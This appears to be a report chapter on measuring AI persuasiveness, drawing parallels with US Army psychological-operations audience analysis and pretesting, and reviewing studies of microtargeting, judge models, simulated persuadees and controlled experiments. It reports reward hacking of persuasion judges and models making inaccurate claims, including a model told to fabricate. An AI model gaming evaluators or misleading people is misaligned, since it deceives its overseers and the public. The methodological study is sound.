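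### What to record about participants

Readers of an evaluation report have to decide whether its result applies to people other than the participants. The Army's worksheet has entries that closely match five of the facts that would help them decide.

Participants' *prior views* matter partly because they limit how far each person's rating can move. Someone who rates a claim at 95 out of 100 can move up only five points, while someone at 50 can move up fifty. A report should therefore give the spread of starting positions as well as their average, because an average of 50 could come from undecided people or from two opposed groups.

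*Knowledge* of the subject can also affect the result. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI help with decisions, cites a study in which people who knew less about the topic and scored lower on cognitive reflection (the habit of checking a first intuition) were more susceptible to deceptive persuasion. A few factual questions before the conversation would be enough to measure knowledge, as long as they don't give away the answers.

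The Army's sample worksheet starts with language and literacy. An AI evaluation should likewise state the language of the conversation and whether the participants use it daily, because a model's fluency and a reader's ability to spot a weak argument can both differ between languages.

*Trust in AI* belongs on the list because participants may know that the message comes from a machine. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, cites one study in which perceived political bias made language models less persuasive and another in which a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people. A sample of AI enthusiasts could therefore overstate a model's influence on everyone else.

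Finally, a report should state *whether the participants could act on the message*. This is the Army's "effectiveness" entry, and it is easy to forget in a survey. Suppose a model raises turnout by four points among people who are eligible to vote, but 30 percent of the sample are not eligible. The average effect across the whole sample would be 2.8 points, and the 1.2-point difference would be due to the sample rather than the model. The same problem arises in a donation test whose participants have no money to spare.

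Most of this information about an audience is practical to record. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large study, recorded participants' initial attitudes and their written reasons for them, along with age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the attitude and the importance they gave the issue.

The report should also show how the sample came about. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day study of personalised chatbots, reports that of 1,381 people who completed the intake survey, 1,107 finished the first session, 999 finished all five and 992 remained in the analysis. The dropout rate did not differ detectably between the groups, which matters because uneven dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. A table of demographics shows that 61 percent of the 992 were men, about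 65 percent had a university degree and the average age was 34, so readers can see that the sample was not a cross-section of the public.

### From describing people to tailoring messages

Everything on that list describes a sample. Testers use this information to show whom the result covers, without changing the message. Tailoring gives the same information to whoever writes the message, so that each person or group receives a different version. *Levers* did both, since some of the data that described its participants also went into the model's instructions or training.

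Target audience analysis rests on the assumption that an army that knows an audience better will persuade it better. In its 2003 manual, the Army tells soldiers that a more thorough worksheet gives them a better chance of changing behaviour. Researchers have tested a version of this claim in elections and with language models.

The most famous claims about tailoring came from SCL, a British company that worked mainly under the brand name Cambridge Analytica. In 2014 a research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence hired SCL for "Project Duco", which assessed how target audience analysis could contribute to the government's strategic communications. The contract was worth £150,000, according to LittleSis' *Contractee of Defence Science and Technology Laboratory UK (DSTL)*, an online database entry that draws on the Guardian. The method also attracted interest in the United States, where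 the US Army War College Press published *Using Target Audience Analysis to Aid Strategic Level Decisionmaking* (Tatham, 2015), a monograph arguing for its use.

For its political work, SCL bought data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic. About 300,000 Facebook users took a personality quiz in Kogan's app, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people in all. Kogan modelled how people's "likes" related to their personality scores, and used the model to predict the personality of users and of friends who had never taken the quiz. SCL and Kogan's company matched the results to about 30 million US voters by name, date of birth and location. SCL then calculated further scores, such as partisanship, to find clusters of similar people whom campaigns could target with advertising.

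SCL's marketing material claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), examined the company's servers and documents and told Parliament that this appeared to be an exaggeration. In September 2015, the largest consumer file on its partial list had about 3,000 data points per person for 100 million people. The personality inventories had ten per person for 30 million.

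SCL mostly used free, widely available software and standard procedures. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data had been used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of SCL's own staff were sceptical, and people inside the company were concerned about the gap between its public statements and its actual work.

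In terms of the worksheet, SCL had evidence about what people liked on Facebook, and it used a statistical model instead of an analyst to guess their personality. SCL was also guessing that a person with that personality would respond to a particular advertisement. The ICO could not establish whether any specific campaign had used Kogan's data. Its findings discredit much of SCL's sales pitch, but because it was investigating data protection, it did not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes.

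### Does tailoring persuade better?

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) directly tested microtargeting, the practice of choosing different messages for different people based on their personal data. According to MIT Sloan, targeting by a single attribute gave some advantage, but combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values, brought no further benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". The advantage varied considerably between the two policies tested, and it shrank in a second experiment that imitated a different kind of campaign. If one attribute works as well as several, using 5,000 attributes would probably have added little.

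In that study, the researchers chose which existing advertisement each person saw. A language model can write a new message for every reader, which might make personal data more useful. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this in an experiment with 8,587 people and four political issues. They built an application that inserted each participant's demographic and political details into instructions for GPT-4 during the experiment. On average, the tailored messages were no more persuasive than those GPT-4 wrote without the details. *Levers* also found that personalisation had only a small effect compared with other factors.

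Other results suggest that personalization does help. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that Matz and colleagues (2024) found messages a model had matched to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive than generic ones. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters in Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) when it had demographic information about its opponents.

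Salvi and colleagues' study is usually cited for an 81.2 percent increase in the odds of persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as evidence that personalisation raises the odds by this much compared with a persuader who has no personal data. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance of persuasion only to about 64 percent. More importantly, if the comparison was with human debaters, the increase combines the effect of personal data with any advantage GPT-4 has over humans without that data. A test of tailoring has to compare the same model with and without the data.

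Even when personalising a message makes it more persuasive, the benefit may be small compared with other differences between people and messages. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford replotted the data from an experiment on personalised political advertisements. People differed hugely in how persuasive they found the advertisements, and the difference in persuasiveness between advertisements was much larger than that between personalised and generic versions. A campaign would have gained more by finding its best advertisement than by personalising a mediocre one.

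People's own impressions are also a poor guide to what persuades them. In one experiment described in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants rated the models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, but those models changed participants' opinions the least. Asking people how convincing a personalised message feels could therefore give the opposite result from measuring their views before and after they see it.

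Evidence on tailoring is still limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study, among those it reviewed, that explicitly implemented personalisation. So far, tailoring seems to help modestly in some settings. The large experiments on politics give the least support to the idea that more personal data means more influence.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

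Most of these experiments involved one message or one conversation. A model that remembers its users might become more influential over time, and Akbulut and colleagues provide some of the little evidence on this. Their 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a model that had no personal information about them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a profile based on a long intake survey of their personality, life events and hobbies.

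Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect. They felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by and rated it as more useful and competent, whichever version they had. Average closeness was 4.22 with the survey-based model, 4.18 with the memory-based one and 4.16 with neither. The groups did not differ detectably in how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

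The outcome closest to persuasion was advice uptake, which participants reported after each session. After the first session, personalisation had lowered uptake by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 points in the survey group, relative to the control group. Uptake then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group. By the study's estimates, that faster rise would have closed only about half of the survey group's gap with the control group by the fifth day.

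Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may come across as presumptuous if it seems to know a stranger. But on the first day, the memory-based model had only the instructions to personalise and no earlier conversations to draw on, and uptake fell almost as much as with the survey-based model. The researchers acknowledge that the difference in instructions may explain the result.

The model in this study was giving advice and had no assigned position to argue for. A model that is trying to persuade might use personal details quite differently. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of about 0.3 SD or more, so the study could have missed smaller ones. They also tested only information that people had given openly. A model that guesses at a person's traits, or has access to their emails and browsing history, might behave differently.

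The result on the first day suggests that persuasion experiments comparing a personalised model with a generic one could be improved by adding a third group. In this group, the model would receive the same instructions to personalise but another participant's profile. If the correct profile persuades no better than the wrong one, any difference from the generic model comes from the instructions rather than from knowledge of the person.

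## Testing messages before they are used

A susceptibility rating is a guess about what will persuade an audience. The Army can check that guess by pretesting a prototype poster on a few people before printing it in bulk. AI developers do something similar when they want to estimate a new model's persuasiveness without running a full experiment. Both often use a cheaper substitute for the real audience, and the results are then reliable only to the extent that the substitute reacts as the audience would.

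### How the Army pretests a message

*FM 3-05.301*, the 2003 manual, puts the pretest before approval so that the approving commander can learn how people reacted to the product. The seven-phase procedure described earlier puts it after approval. The preferred method is a survey of the target audience itself. Soldiers draw a random sample, show people the product and ask everyone the same questions. They avoid leading questions such as "Your country's leader should resign, shouldn't he?" They also reverse some of the answer scales so that people can't just tick the same end of every scale. Surveys take time and access, which the Army calls "luxuries the typical PSYOP unit seldom has".

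If soldiers can't reach the audience, they can assemble a *panel of representatives* with five to a hundred members. Some may be prisoners of war, displaced civilians or defectors who used to belong to the audience. The Army warns that former members no longer live under the same conditions as the people still there. Prisoners may also say what they think their captors want to hear. The Army recommends telling them that it is important to answer as they personally feel, but this seems unlikely to reassure a prisoner. Defectors are also a poor test of a surrender leaflet because they have already chosen to leave their side.

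In a *group consultation*, 5 to 15 people discuss the product. This quickly produces a range of opinions, but people tend to side with the majority to avoid criticism from their peers. Interviewing them one at a time removes this pressure.

Finally, a *panel of experts* who know the culture, and who should have lived in the country recently, can read the product and predict whether people will notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. The Army calls this the "simplest and most frequently used method", so the most common pretest involves nobody from the audience. The Army also says the method is valid only to the extent that the experts can put themselves in the audience's place.

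### What a sample of 100 villagers can show

Even the preferred method has limits. In the Army's example, a soldier has an alphabetical list of 1,000 villagers and wants to question 100. The soldier draws a number from one to ten, say five, and picks the fifth name and every tenth name after it.

Suppose 50 of the 100 say they intend to vote. If we treat the sample as random, the 95 percent margin of error for a share *p*, in a sample of *n* people from a population of *N*, is

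1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × √[(*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)].

The first part gives 9.8 percentage points. The last factor reduces this to 9.3, because the soldier has already questioned a tenth of the village. So the true share is probably between about 41 and 59 percent.

After the posters go up, the soldier draws a fresh sample of 100. Both surveys contain sampling error, so the margin for the difference between them is 9.3 × √2, or about 13 points. A measured rise from 50 to 60 percent could easily be due to chance. Even if intentions really rose by 13 points, the two surveys would detect the rise only about half the time. The rise would have to be about 19 points for the surveys to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and that is a large effect for a poster.

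Questioning the same 100 people twice is more precise. If ten people switch to "yes" and two switch to "no", the net rise is eight points, with a margin of error of only about six. But the first interview may get people thinking about the election. Neither design can show that the posters caused the rise.

The Army also describes a sample of 150 from a village with 200 wealthy, 600 average and 200 poor residents, taking 50 from each group. This is a good way to compare the groups, but the raw total would misrepresent the village. If 70 percent of the wealthy residents and 40 percent of everyone else liked the poster, half the sample would like it, compared with 46 percent of the village. AI researchers who recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a policy need to weight each group by its share of the public before reporting a public average.

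### Can anyone predict what will persuade?

The campaign advertisements discussed earlier gave reason to doubt that experts predict persuasion well enough to justify the Army's reliance on them. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) adds to that doubt. It compared political professionals' predictions about 172 written political messages with those of ordinary people. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, both groups did barely better than chance, and the professionals did no better than the public.

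Campaigns have traditionally combined the Army's two weakest methods, expert judgment and focus groups. Experts designed an advertisement, showed it to 10 or 15 people and adjusted it in response. The campaigns that Hewitt and colleagues studied ran experiments instead, so they didn't have to predict an advertisement's effect.

Audience members' ratings of how persuasive they find messages appear to be a poor guide to which message will work better. In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined 151 pairs of messages that had both such ratings and measurements of their actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in only 58 percent of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was about −0.05.

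Defenders of ratings of perceived effectiveness often cite a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), which found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes. O'Keefe answers that this correlation comes from comparing people, while a pretest has to compare messages. Even if people who rate a message highly are more likely to be persuaded by it, the message with the higher average rating may not persuade more people.

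Here is an invented example. Two anti-smoking posters each go to 100 smokers, half of whom were already thinking of quitting.

| | Poster A | Poster B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating by the 50 thinking of quitting | 8 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Average rating by the 50 committed smokers | 4 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
| Quit among those thinking of quitting | 20 | 24 |
| Quit among committed smokers | 2 | 4 |
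| **Average rating overall** | **6 out of 10** | **5 out of 10** |
| **Total who quit** | **22** | **28** |

Smokers who rated the posters highly were much more likely to quit, because those who were ready to quit liked both posters. A campaign that chose by average rating would still have picked the worse poster.

Predicting which message will persuade more people is also hard because messages often differ little in their effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or present both sides of an argument. On average, the choice made only a small difference. If two posters differ by one point in their real effect, even a good judge will often pick the weaker one.

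A pretest works better if it measures people's attitudes after they see a message instead of asking what they think of the message. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, an analysis of 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of different kinds of message was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So a tester who can't observe behaviour can usually still find out which message works better. The size of the effect can differ between outcomes, as it did between belief and sharing in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

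### Judge models as expert panels

A judge model does the job of the Army's expert panel. It makes more sense to check such a model against the pooled opinion of many people than against one person's, because people disagree a great deal. Robinson and colleagues had seven crowdworkers compare each of 1,386 pairs of debate excerpts, and agreement between them was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers pooled the answers, the rankings of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters were each almost the same as the overall ranking (0.92 to 0.99).

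*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on generating arguments with language models, did this with 288 participants. Its leave-one-out test removes one person from the group, then compares how well the judge model and that person agree with the rest. The judge model matched or beat the person 84 percent of the time. It also agreed with the majority in 72 percent of cases. By this standard it was a good substitute for one more rater, at least on the one topic tested.

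Dementaviciute and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against 211 human verdicts on which of two written justifications was more persuasive. The two agreed 77 percent of the time. Some agreement would occur by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the older model that had judged the original version of the test. Only one of the three tests that used a judge had published human verdicts, so the researchers couldn't check the other two in this way. On one of those, Benign Request, replacing the judge with another model also changed the ranking noticeably (ρ = 0.73).

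These are respectable results for predicting what people *think of* an argument. But O'Keefe found that people's ratings of messages are almost useless for ranking their actual effects, so a judge model could match human raters perfectly and still fail to identify the message that changes the most minds. None of these checks measured whether the readers' own views had changed.

### Simulated persuadees as stand-ins

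A simulated persuadee has the same role in testing as the Army's prisoner or defector. Its output is a change in stated opinion, which seems closer to what testers want to measure, but the evidence for this method is weaker. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed 30 automated methods from 27 papers, only some of which had any human validation. Dementaviciute and colleagues summarise agreement with people as strong for methods that score arguments but mixed for those that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

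*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and decided, for each reply separately, whether it had changed their mind. Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be wrong half the time. The models were wrong in 41 to 46 percent of cases, which gives kappas of only 0.08 to 0.18.

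Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GLM-4.7 had similar error rates but opposite biases. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite mostly erred by accepting replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting replies that had succeeded. A tester using Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as a persuadee would find almost every model persuasive, but a tester using GLM-4.7 might find the same models fairly harmless.

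The models also responded to different features of the text than people did. People were more likely to change their view after a reply that introduced new material or used confident language. Replies did better with the models when they stayed close to the original post, and confident language made no clear difference. Replies with more words like "we" and "our" did worse with the models but not with people. The models also agreed with each other much more than with people, so adding more models to a panel may just repeat the same mistakes, much as people in a group discussion side with the majority.

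This test was difficult because each model had to predict one stranger's reaction from a single post, and some of the "failed" replies may have failed only because the poster never read them. Human observers might not have done much better. A safety tester usually needs something easier, such as the average effect of one model compared with another.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave the models more information about each person. 391 people in the UK rated their support for three proposals, such as a universal basic income, on a five-point scale. For each proposal, they then read three Reddit comments and rated their support again. Six models simulated each participant, given that person's answers about demographics and personality, their familiarity with the topic and their real starting opinion.

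Five of the six models showed no statistically significant bias in the average final opinion, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5-Mini's average was almost exactly right, yet it missed the typical participant's answer by 0.82 points on the five-point scale. The simulated people also changed their opinion more often than real people, but by smaller amounts. Like the prisoner who gives the expected answer, a model may treat the mere mention of a possible change as a cue to make one. Pohl and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

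The models' rankings of the most convincing comments had essentially no correlation with the participants' rankings (−0.04 to 0.02), partly because participants disagreed so much with each other. When the models also had to invent the starting opinions, all six produced significantly biased results. Adding demographic and personality details didn't consistently help. A persona such as "a 19-year-old student from Leeds" may make a simulated persuadee look realistic without making it respond more like a real student.

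The choice of persona can also change the results. When Dementaviciute and colleagues tested how well models persuade simulated people to eat less meat, the ranking of models for an easily persuaded persona correlated at −0.30 with the ranking for a stubborn one. The pooled score is reliable, but it averages two rankings that partly contradict each other.

It may be possible to build better stand-ins. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to report their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted early and then partly reverted. The researchers also built a simulated person with an explicit network of related beliefs. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention span raises the probability of believing that social media makes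 people stupid. The system splits each message into separate claims and uses them to adjust the probabilities in the network before writing a reply.

A judge model scored this persuadee's behaviour at 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary simulated persuadees. But this uses one model standing in for people to validate another. Evidence that the persuadee ranks persuaders in the same order as people do would be more convincing, because Moore and colleagues found that switching between simulated persuadees changed the ranking of frontier models.

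Other validation studies could borrow the design of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). Human and AI persuaders first tried to persuade a bot programmed to respond rationally, then human participants who had been assigned a set of values to act on. Because the task stays the same, researchers can see whether an advantage in persuading the bot holds with people, who may also respond to emotion or authority.

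### Validating a cheap test

A judge model or simulated persuadee is worth using if it gives roughly the same answer as an experiment with people would. A developer can check this once on a human sample and then use the cheap test between larger studies. The procedure could look like this:

1. Write down what the cheap test is for, such as ranking models or detecting an increase in persuasiveness, and how well it has to agree with people to be useful. Do this before seeing any results.
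2. Collect messages from several models on the topics the test is supposed to cover. Include some that should fail, such as texts about an unrelated subject.
3. Randomly assign each participant to one message, and ask for their opinion on the issue before and after. Don't rely on their opinion of the message.
4. Run the cheap test on the same messages. Give simulated persuadees the participants' real starting opinions.
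5. Compare the two rankings of messages, or of models if the test is for ranking models. Check that the cheap test also does better than trivial predictors such as the length of the text or the general capability of the model that wrote it.
6. If you adjust the judge's instructions to improve agreement, confirm the improvement on messages you haven't used yet.

The hardest part is getting enough messages. Suppose the messages' true effects have an SD of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and individual participants' changes of opinion have an SD of 15 points. If *n* people see each message, the reliability of the measured effects is

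*s*_b² / (*s*_b² + *s*_w²/*n*),

where *s*_b is the SD between messages and *s*_w the SD between people who saw the same message. Dementaviciute and colleagues used this formula to plan their own sample sizes, with models in place of messages.

With 5,000 participants, a tester could show 10 messages to 500 people each, for a reliability of 0.90, or 40 messages to 125 people each, for a reliability of 0.69. The first option measures each message more precisely, but the second is better for validating a judge, because a useless judge could reach a correlation of about 0.65 by luck with 10 messages but only about 0.31 with 40. With 40 messages, noise in the human data would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of around 0.83, so the tester shouldn't demand much more than that.

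The same problem is worse for a test that ranks models, because a study of five models has only five points to correlate, even if it includes thousands of messages. Developers could add older models, or versions told to argue badly, to get a wider range. They would still need to check separately that the test can distinguish between the strongest models.

### When a validated test stops working

A judge's validation holds only while the messages resemble those in the human study. The most serious threat is a developer training a model to earn high scores from the judge, because the training also rewards messages that the judge overrates. The Army's procedure can have a similar problem. If a unit revises a poster in response to its experts' criticism and the same experts then approve the new version, their approval is weak evidence that it will work on anyone else.

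Simulated persuadees can fail in the same way. Moore and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where an AI system scores well without doing what its designers intended. A model trained against an unrealistic persuadee would learn that persuadee's quirks. In their tests, an ordinary simulated persuadee moved towards the position of a naive persuader, while one with a belief network moved slightly away. It is therefore useful to keep a bad persuader in every test, because if it starts to succeed, the persuadee is too easy to move.

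A tester can also look for other signs in the text itself, such as replies that increasingly repeat the other side's wording, which Chen and colleagues found appealed to models but not to people. Length may also affect the ranking, so it helps to recalculate it with the effect of length removed. When Dementaviciute and colleagues did this for the Rewrite Text test, the ranking barely changed (ρ = 0.93), which suggests that length had little effect on it.

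If the score rises with the judge used in training but not with a different judge, training has probably fitted the model to the first judge's preferences. A rise with both is weaker evidence of persuasiveness than it seems, because models share many preferences. If scores bunch near the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish between strong persuaders.

Test scores can also change because the model used as the persuadee has changed. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to be less vulnerable to persuasion and reduced their opinion-shift scores by up to 62 percent. Such training may help protect AI systems that talk to each other. But if a provider made a similar change to a model that testers were using as a persuadee, every persuader would look safer, although people would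 be as easy to persuade as before. Testers can avoid this by using a fixed, dated version of the persuadee and rerunning some old conversations whenever they have to replace it.

The most direct check is to test the models on people again. If 500 people talk with the old model and 500 with the new one, and individual changes of opinion have an SD of 15 points, the margin of error for the difference between the models is about 1.9 points. If the cheap test shows a large increase in persuasiveness but the difference in this experiment is close to zero, the developer needs to validate the cheap test again before relying on it.

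## Running a controlled experiment on persuasion

A tester needs an experiment with people to find out how far a message shifts opinions or behaviour. The U.S. Army ran large experiments of this kind on its own soldiers during the Second World War and met many of the problems that AI testers face now.

### The "Why We Fight" experiments

The "Why We Fight" films explained the background of the war to American soldiers. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) describes how a small War Department group, mostly psychologists, tested the first four films.

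The researchers' main method was a controlled comparison in which some soldiers saw a film, others did not, and both groups answered questions about the facts it covered and about their opinions. Without the group that had not seen the film, the researchers could not have separated its effect from that of the news, which all the men were following. They also asked soldiers what they thought of the films but treated those answers as secondary, according to a June 1949 summary from the Social Science Research Council.

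The films produced large gains in factual knowledge, smaller changes in opinion, and little or no change in motivation. A soldier might learn a lot about the air war from *The Battle of Britain* without becoming more willing to fight. If the researchers had tested only knowledge, they could have concluded that the films were very successful.

For one film, they measured the effects soon after the showing and again much later. The men forgot facts at the normal rate, but some of the changes in opinion lasted and a few grew. *Sleeper Effect In Psychology* describes the best-known example, in which men who saw *The Battle of Britain* had little extra sympathy for the British after five days but more after nine weeks. A common explanation of this "sleeper effect", given in *Persuasion and attitude change*, is that people remember a message but forget that it came from a dubious source. The effect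 is less certain than its fame suggests, because the original finding rested on only some of the opinion questions and psychologists later failed to reproduce a sleeper effect in seven attempts.

The group also varied the message. Some men received arguments for only one side of a controversial issue, while others also received the opposing arguments. The two-sided version worked better on men who initially disagreed and on men with more schooling, while the one-sided version worked better on less educated men who already agreed. The researchers came to think that experiments like this one were more useful in practice than tests of a single film, because the results could also guide future films.

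War Department agencies often asked which medium, such as film or lectures, worked best. The researchers pointed out that comparing one film with one lecture can't answer this, because that film might just be a good one. A fair comparison needs a sizeable sample of works in each medium, for the same reason that it needs a sample of people. An AI experiment that uses only one issue and one set of instructions has the same weakness.

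### Why field units did not follow

These experiments took place more than fifty years before the 2003 manual, yet the Army's procedure for psychological operations still compares an audience mainly with its own past. Hovland and colleagues partly explain why. Controlled experiments were much less feasible overseas than in the United States, so staff overseas mostly ran surveys, even though they were studying American soldiers. In a training camp at home, the Army could decide who saw a film and hand everyone a questionnaire. A unit dropping leaflets behind enemy lines can't choose who reads them or give everyone a questionnaire, and a radio broadcast reaches anyone with a receiver.

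Incentives are another likely reason. A commander who believes a surrender leaflet saves lives will not want to withhold it from half of the enemy's positions, and the results might arrive too late to use in the operation.

Still, some units could have randomised. Suppose a unit has posters about landmines for only 20 of 40 villages this month. It could draw lots to decide which villages get them first and use the other 20 as controls. The cost would be small, but so would the amount of information, because neighbours resemble each other. If *m* people answer in each village and the correlation between neighbours' answers is *ρ*, the sample is worth its actual size divided by

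1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 50 people per village and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 1,000 people are worth about 290 independent ones.

### Choosing a control group

Online experiments avoid most of these obstacles because a computer can assign each participant separately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The paper reports 76,977 participants across three experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives the number of people as more than 42,000. The figures presumably differ because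 some people took part more than once.

Talking with a friendly chatbot for nine minutes might make people more agreeable whatever it says, and a control group that simply waits can't rule this out. Later experiments therefore had the control group talk to a chatbot too, about something like recycling or artificial sweeteners. This makes the groups alike in time spent, typing and contact with an AI, but it does not hide the purpose of the study. Someone who has just heard a long case for a policy can guess what the researchers are looking for and may raise their rating to please them.

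Uneven dropout is another risk. If an argumentative model annoys the people who disagree with it so much that they leave, it will look more persuasive than it is. *Levers* lost about 2 to 4 percent of participants after assignment, with some sign of uneven losses between groups. The main results held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

### Training, instructions and accuracy

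*Levers* is the broadest study of what makes a model more persuasive. It varied the model's size, training, instructions and access to personal data. The version accepted by *Science* gives both the gains in persuasiveness and the effect they add to, which makes the gains easier to judge.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word text by it | 6.9 | 3.6 |
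| Choosing the most promising replies, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, so that it matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

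Ordinary commercial training can affect persuasiveness just as much. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. So a developer can't assume that an updated model is as persuasive as the version it tested, even if the name hasn't changed. A test of an open-source model as released may also understate how persuasive someone could make it with cheap extra training.

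Of the eight instructions the researchers tried, telling the model to use facts and evidence made it the most persuasive. This worked better than storytelling or moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's moral values. Moral reframing did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight instructions, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

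Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points and nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

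False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. More likely, a model trying to produce 25 facts in one conversation runs out of true ones and adds false ones. This result concerns ordinary political issues, and lying may help more when arguing for a conspiracy theory, which has fewer true facts to support it.

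The advantage of fact-heavy instructions is also less general than *Levers* suggests. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 participants and two US issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Their first experiment reused the fact-heavy instruction word for word. Across all the models, it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. The averages from the second experiment hide large differences between models:

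| Model | Plain instruction | Fact-heavy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The figures in the table are percentage-point changes in the share of people who took the model's side. GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the fact-heavy one, and a developer that tested it with only the fact-heavy instruction would have missed nearly half of its measured effect. The ranking looked more stable when Chen and colleagues averaged over the two instructions. Claude came first on both issues in both experiments, and Grok came last every time except on the minimum wage in the first experiment, where it narrowly beat GPT-4.1. The figures are also quite uncertain, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points.

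When given the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as call their representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. That doesn't show that the appeals caused the larger change, since a model may make them mostly to people who are already changing their minds.

### Comparing models with human persuaders

A safety tester often wants to know what a model adds to the persuasion that people already face from campaigns, salespeople and each other.

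Early comparisons found little difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It reported the difference as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in SDs and corrected slightly for small samples. The average was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

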